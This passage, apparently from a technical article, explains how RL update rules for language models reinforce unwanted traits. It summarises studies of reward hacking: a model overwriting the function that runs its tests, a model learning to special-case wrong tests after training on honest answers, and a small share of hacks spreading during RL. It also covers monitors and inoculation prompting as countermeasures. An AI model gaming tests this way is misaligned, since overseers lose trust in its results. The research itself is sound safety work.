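Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO when developers don't trust the reward. GRPO may do better in that case partly because it takes smaller steps. If one answer in a group of eight contains the phrase, its advantage is 6 under RLOO and 2.65 under GRPO, so RLOO reinforces that answer more than twice as strongly at the same learning rate. Consistent with this, RLOO learned fastest in these runs and GRPO slowest.

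Less extreme rewards had the same problem. One scored only the structure of the output and strongly favoured refusals. The smallest model exploited it in 42.6% of outputs, and a 32-billion-parameter model did so in 18.3%. Checking for keywords from a reference answer lowered these figures to 25.5% and 11.9%. In several settings, exploitation was more common among outputs whose reward had risen during training than among all outputs, as the covariance rule predicts when the reward favours the wrong trait.

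#### Removing bad samples or penalizing them

If a monitor can spot the unwanted behaviour, a developer can either drop the flagged answers or penalize them. This is similar to the choice between training only on the highest-reward samples and also training against the lowest-reward ones.

*Steering RL Training* compares two ways of handling answers flagged by a monitor, penalizing them and dropping them, on programming problems with a loophole. The model, Qwen3-4B, could earn the reward by overwriting the function that runs the tests. Without any intervention, it learned to do this in every run within about 80 to 100 steps, and ended up doing so 79% of the time. Penalizing flagged answers reduced this more than dropping them did. But when the monitor was inaccurate, penalties also reduced programming ability more, because they lowered the probability of honest solutions that the monitor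 had flagged by mistake.

### When two traits always occur together

The covariance rule can't predict which of two traits a model will learn if they always appear together, because both then have the same covariance with the weights. An early experiment suggests that the model learns whichever is easier for it to detect.

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) trained the small model GPT-2 with PPO to continue film reviews. The reward favoured positive text when the prompt had a target feature and negative text when it didn't. In one task, the target feature was a rating above 6 out of 10, and an irrelevant feature was the word "review" before the rating. If the two always occurred together in training, the model could earn the full reward by using either.

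A feature counted as easier to extract if a simple classifier needed fewer bits to learn it from the model's internal representations. The easier the target feature was to extract relative to the irrelevant one, the more reward the model earned on test prompts that had only one of the two. High reward on these prompts meant the model was relying on the target feature.

Separating the features in some training prompts helped, but harder targets needed more of these prompts. For one easy target, having the irrelevant feature appear alone in 1% of training prompts was enough for the model to learn to ignore it. The rating task needed 5%, and a task that depended on counting spaces needed 50%. The evidence is limited to a small, old model, and Cruz and colleagues left out runs that failed to reach a good reward.

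Those features belonged to prompts, but the same reasoning should apply to features of answers, such as accuracy and length. Training on only the best and worst answers is more prone to this problem than training on the full group, because it drops the middle answers that could separate the effect of accuracy from that of length.

### Traits that were only present in the samples

The covariance rule assumes that the samples come from the policy being trained, in response to the same prompts. Often they don't. Suppose that a trait occurs at rate q in the samples and at rate p in the policy's own answers, and that one parameter controls how likely the trait is. The average push on that parameter is then proportional to

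Cov(t, w) + w̄ · (q − p)

where the covariance is now taken over the samples. The second term pulls the policy's rate towards the samples' rate, whatever the rewards are. In a best-and-worst or full-group update, the weights sum to zero, so w̄ is zero and this term disappears. In a top-only update, w̄ is positive, and the model copies whatever its samples have in common.

#### Faulty steps in correct solutions

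The first detailed evidence of accidental reinforcement came from mathematics, where a verifier accepts a solution with a faulty step if the final answer is correct. *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about a girl saving for a $100 wallet. Halfway through, the model's solution incorrectly states that she needs $200 in total. The later steps don't use this figure, and the solution ends with the correct answer, that she still needs $5.

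In one study, researchers had stronger models write new problems and solutions, fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on these, and then applied RFT. They kept the set of problems fixed at 8,000 or 16,000 and increased the number of correct solutions from 10,000 to 50,000. The test error eventually stopped falling, and on GSM8K it rose. They blamed faulty steps in the additional solutions.

To test this, they found steps that usually led the model to a wrong answer and inserted them into solutions that still ended correctly. RFT on these solutions produced a worse model than the one it started from, and the new model often made more such errors. This shows that top-only training copies faulty steps in its data, but not that filtering makes them more common. A step that usually leads to a wrong answer should be rarer among correct solutions than among all solutions, so in an unaltered sample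 its covariance with reward would be negative and training would make it less common. Inserting the steps made q much larger than p.

Wrong solutions helped only when training showed where they went wrong. Per-step DPO, the method that worked, samples several continuations from each step of a wrong solution. It finds the first step from which the model is least likely to recover and uses the solution cut off at that step as the rejected answer. Models trained with ordinary DPO on complete solutions did no better than the starting model. Ordinary DPO raises the probability of every step in the correct solution, including faulty ones, and lowers the probability of every step in the wrong solution, including sound ones. When Setlur and colleagues applied per-step DPO to the model that had picked up the inserted errors, its accuracy rose by more than 6%.

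#### The eight-fold figure

The paper's full title refers to an eightfold gain in training efficiency from incorrect data, which means that per-step DPO was as accurate as fine-tuning on about eight times as many synthetic problems. RFT on correct solutions alone was as accurate as fine-tuning on about twice as many.

The gain in accuracy is smaller than it sounds because errors fall slowly as data is added. Setlur and colleagues found that the error rate fell in proportion to D^(−0.15) on GSM8K and D^(−0.05) on MATH, where D is the number of synthetic examples. By these formulas, eight times the data reduces errors by 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH, and doubling the data reduces them by 10% and 3%. The method also reduces only the number of problems needed, not the computation, since it has to sample continuations from many steps.

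On a simple path-finding task, per-step DPO did not improve a starting model that had already memorized its training data. The method can also reinforce a faulty step if the model usually recovers from it, because the step then looks useful.

Later work suggests that comparing whole answers in a group can also discourage faulty steps. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' symbol-rewriting task, models trained with RFT learned more invalid shortcuts than models trained with GRPO.

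### Honest answers that taught a model to cheat

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model cheated more often after training, even though every answer in its training set was an honest solution.

Each programming problem came with test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass them all only by treating the wrong one as a special case, which counted as a hack. Azarbal and colleagues encouraged this in the system prompt they gave GPT-4o-mini: "Make sure you pass the tests, even if you must special-case your solution". They also told the model that it would otherwise get no reward. With this prompt, 28% of the sampled answers were hacks.

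They then removed the hacks. They sampled ten answers per problem to find honest ones and used another language model to discard any remaining hacks. They also checked many answers by hand and caught two or three hacks that the model had missed. The final set had 146 answers, each with written reasoning followed by code.

They trained GPT-4o-mini on these answers in two ways, once keeping the system prompt that encouraged hacking and once leaving it out. They tested both versions on new problems of the same kind, with and without the prompt. Training with the prompt lowered the rate of hacking, while training without it raised the rate significantly above the original model's. The increase was nearly as large as the one from ordinary training on a set made up entirely of hacks.

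#### What the model copied

The code was honest, but the reasoning often discussed the tests. According to a language model's count, the reasoning mentioned test cases in 50% of the answers, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and pointed out an incorrect test case in 20%. Some of the reasoning considered a workaround before rejecting it. The encouraging prompt had produced this reasoning, and after the prompt was removed, the model learned to reason this way without being asked.

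The term w̄ · (q − p) describes this well. Reasoning about tests was common in the samples (high q) and presumably much rarer in the model's answers to the plain prompt (low p), so imitating the samples made it more common. When the encouraging prompt was kept, the model already reasoned that way, so p was close to q and the model had little to learn except not to hack.

Azarbal and colleagues used the same 146 answers to train three larger models without the encouraging prompt. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked a lot before this training. In every model, leaving the prompt out led to more hacking than keeping it. Because the effect transferred to other models, it probably didn't come entirely from hidden patterns that only GPT-4o-mini could pick up from its own text.

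#### Objections

Readers of the post questioned how surprising the result was. One said they would expect more hacking if most of the reasoning was as suspicious as the published examples. Azarbal and colleagues then checked ten random answers and judged two suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent. So the effect didn't depend on every example being suspicious, but half of the training set mentioned the tests.

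Another reader worried that filtering out hacks could leave mostly problems that offer little opportunity to hack, on which talk of hacking is harmless. Sampling ten answers per problem reduces this risk, because even problems with frequent hacks usually get an honest answer. A third reader objected to the comparison with training on hacks, because that run had kept the encouraging prompt and its model might have learned only to follow instructions.

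Several readers asked for a run trained on the code without the reasoning, which would show whether the effect comes from the reasoning. Azarbal and colleagues agreed this would be valuable. They tested only this programming task and a multiple-choice version of it.

The changed prompt partly caused the result, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of top-only training. The run that kept the prompt is closer to ordinary practice, and in that run selecting honest answers made the model more honest. But developers sometimes sample with one prompt and train with another, for example to teach a model to do without a long set of instructions. In such cases, filtering on final answers won't remove everything the sampling prompt added.

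#### Changing the prompt the other way

The prompt used in training affects how much a model learns to cheat. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* trains models on answers under a more permissive prompt than the one that produced them. This limited how much the models learned to favour a known evaluation metric over sound work, to write code only for the tests, or to deceive. Training on answers under a less permissive prompt than the one that produced them strongly encouraged these behaviours.

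*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) applies the same idea to data that already contains hacks. In each programming example, the solution passed the test shown in the prompt but could fail others. A model trained with an added instruction to hack, which was removed after training, hacked less and solved more problems correctly than a model trained without the instruction. Four instructions unrelated to hacking worked much worse, so changing the prompt after training is not enough. The instruction has to make the unwanted trait expected, which brings p closer to q.

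#### A small trace can be enough

A few bad examples in the training data can have a large effect if reinforcement learning follows. *Countdown-Code* (2026) fine-tuned models on about 15,600 examples from another model, fewer than 200 of which (1.2%) exploited a flaw in the reward. Without fine-tuning first, the models it tested did not learn to exploit the flaw during reinforcement learning.

After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never exploited it. But all of them learned to do so within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters did so more than 96% of the time in the final evaluation. Both kinds of accident contributed, because imitation introduced a trait that the policy had hardly ever shown and reinforcement learning then strengthened it. A filter that lets through 1% of hacks may therefore seem good enough after fine-tuning but still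 lead to hacking during reinforcement learning.

### Forgetting unrelated skills

Training on one task can also make a model worse at others. Researchers agree that reinforcement learning causes less of this forgetting than fine-tuning, but they disagree about why. Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained models on a series of tasks. Fine-tuning made the models forget earlier tasks, while reinforcement learning did about as well as training on all the tasks together. Two other groups interpret Lai and colleagues as attributing this to how the update weights its samples, including its use of wrong answers, but both found evidence that fresh samples matter more.

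*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) ran the most direct test. It trained a 3-billion-parameter model on science questions and measured forgetting on unrelated benchmarks. It compared four methods, one for each combination of fresh or fixed samples, with or without wrong answers.

| | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples | Little forgetting | Little forgetting (GRPO) |
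| Fixed samples from elsewhere | More forgetting (fine-tuning) | More forgetting (SimPO, a relative of DPO) |

A top-only update on fresh samples preserved old skills about as well as GRPO did. Adding wrong answers to fixed data didn't help.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*, with larger models and more tasks. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic puzzles. The table shows their results in percentage points, averaged over both models and all three tasks.

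| Training | Gain on the trained task | Loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's correct answers | 17.6 | 25.4 |
| REINFORCE | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| GRPO | 24.7 | 0.5 |

The paper's version of REINFORCE gives correct answers a weight of 1 and wrong ones 0, so in effect it trains only on the highest-reward samples, using fresh ones. It learned much less than GRPO but forgot almost as little. The clearest exception was Llama trained to follow instructions, which lost 7.7 points on other tasks with REINFORCE and 3.4 with GRPO. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference except for Llama models on this task.

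Chen and colleagues also tested standard RFT, which trains on a fixed set of samples from the initial model. It caused severe forgetting, even though the model was learning from its own answers. Drawing new samples at the start of each epoch mostly prevented this. On two Qwen models, this version matched or beat the accuracy of fine-tuning on a larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting. A developer who prefers top-only training can therefore avoid most of the forgetting without sampling at every step, which takes more computation.

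#### Why fresh samples help

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that forgetting depends on how far the policy moves on the new task. The KL divergence between the original and trained models on that task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment, and 71% with language models. Training on fresh samples keeps this divergence small because the model learns only from answers it already gives.

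To check the explanation, the researchers worked out which set of correct labels was closest to the small model's existing predictions. Fine-tuning on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In another test, fine-tuning a model on answers from one trained with reinforcement learning preserved old skills as well as reinforcement learning had. Forgetting therefore depends more on which answers the model learns to give than on the training method.

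Chen and colleagues found that KL divergence didn't always predict forgetting in their experiments. Distance from the initial policy also doesn't easily explain why standard RFT forgets so much, since RFT's target is the closest always-correct policy to the initial one. A likely reason is that training continues past that target. RFT trains on a fixed set of samples, so it keeps fitting their exact wording after the model has nothing left to learn about the task. With fresh samples, the average update from correct answers falls to zero once the model always answers correctly.

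*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) uses a simple mathematical model to show how this can damage other skills. The model can express the same meaning through several outputs that differ in style. Every training example has the right meaning, but one style is over-represented. Learning to favour that style changes parameters that also help to determine meaning, so the model starts to misclassify inputs it used to get right. Reinforcement learning with exact gradients avoids this if the model starts out equally likely to use each style, because the reward doesn't depend on style. With a limited sample of prompts, some drift remains.

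None of these experiments tested a best-and-worst update on fresh pairs drawn from the current policy. SimPO used fixed pairs whose wrong answers came from another model, so its poor result is weak evidence about how fresh pairs would perform.
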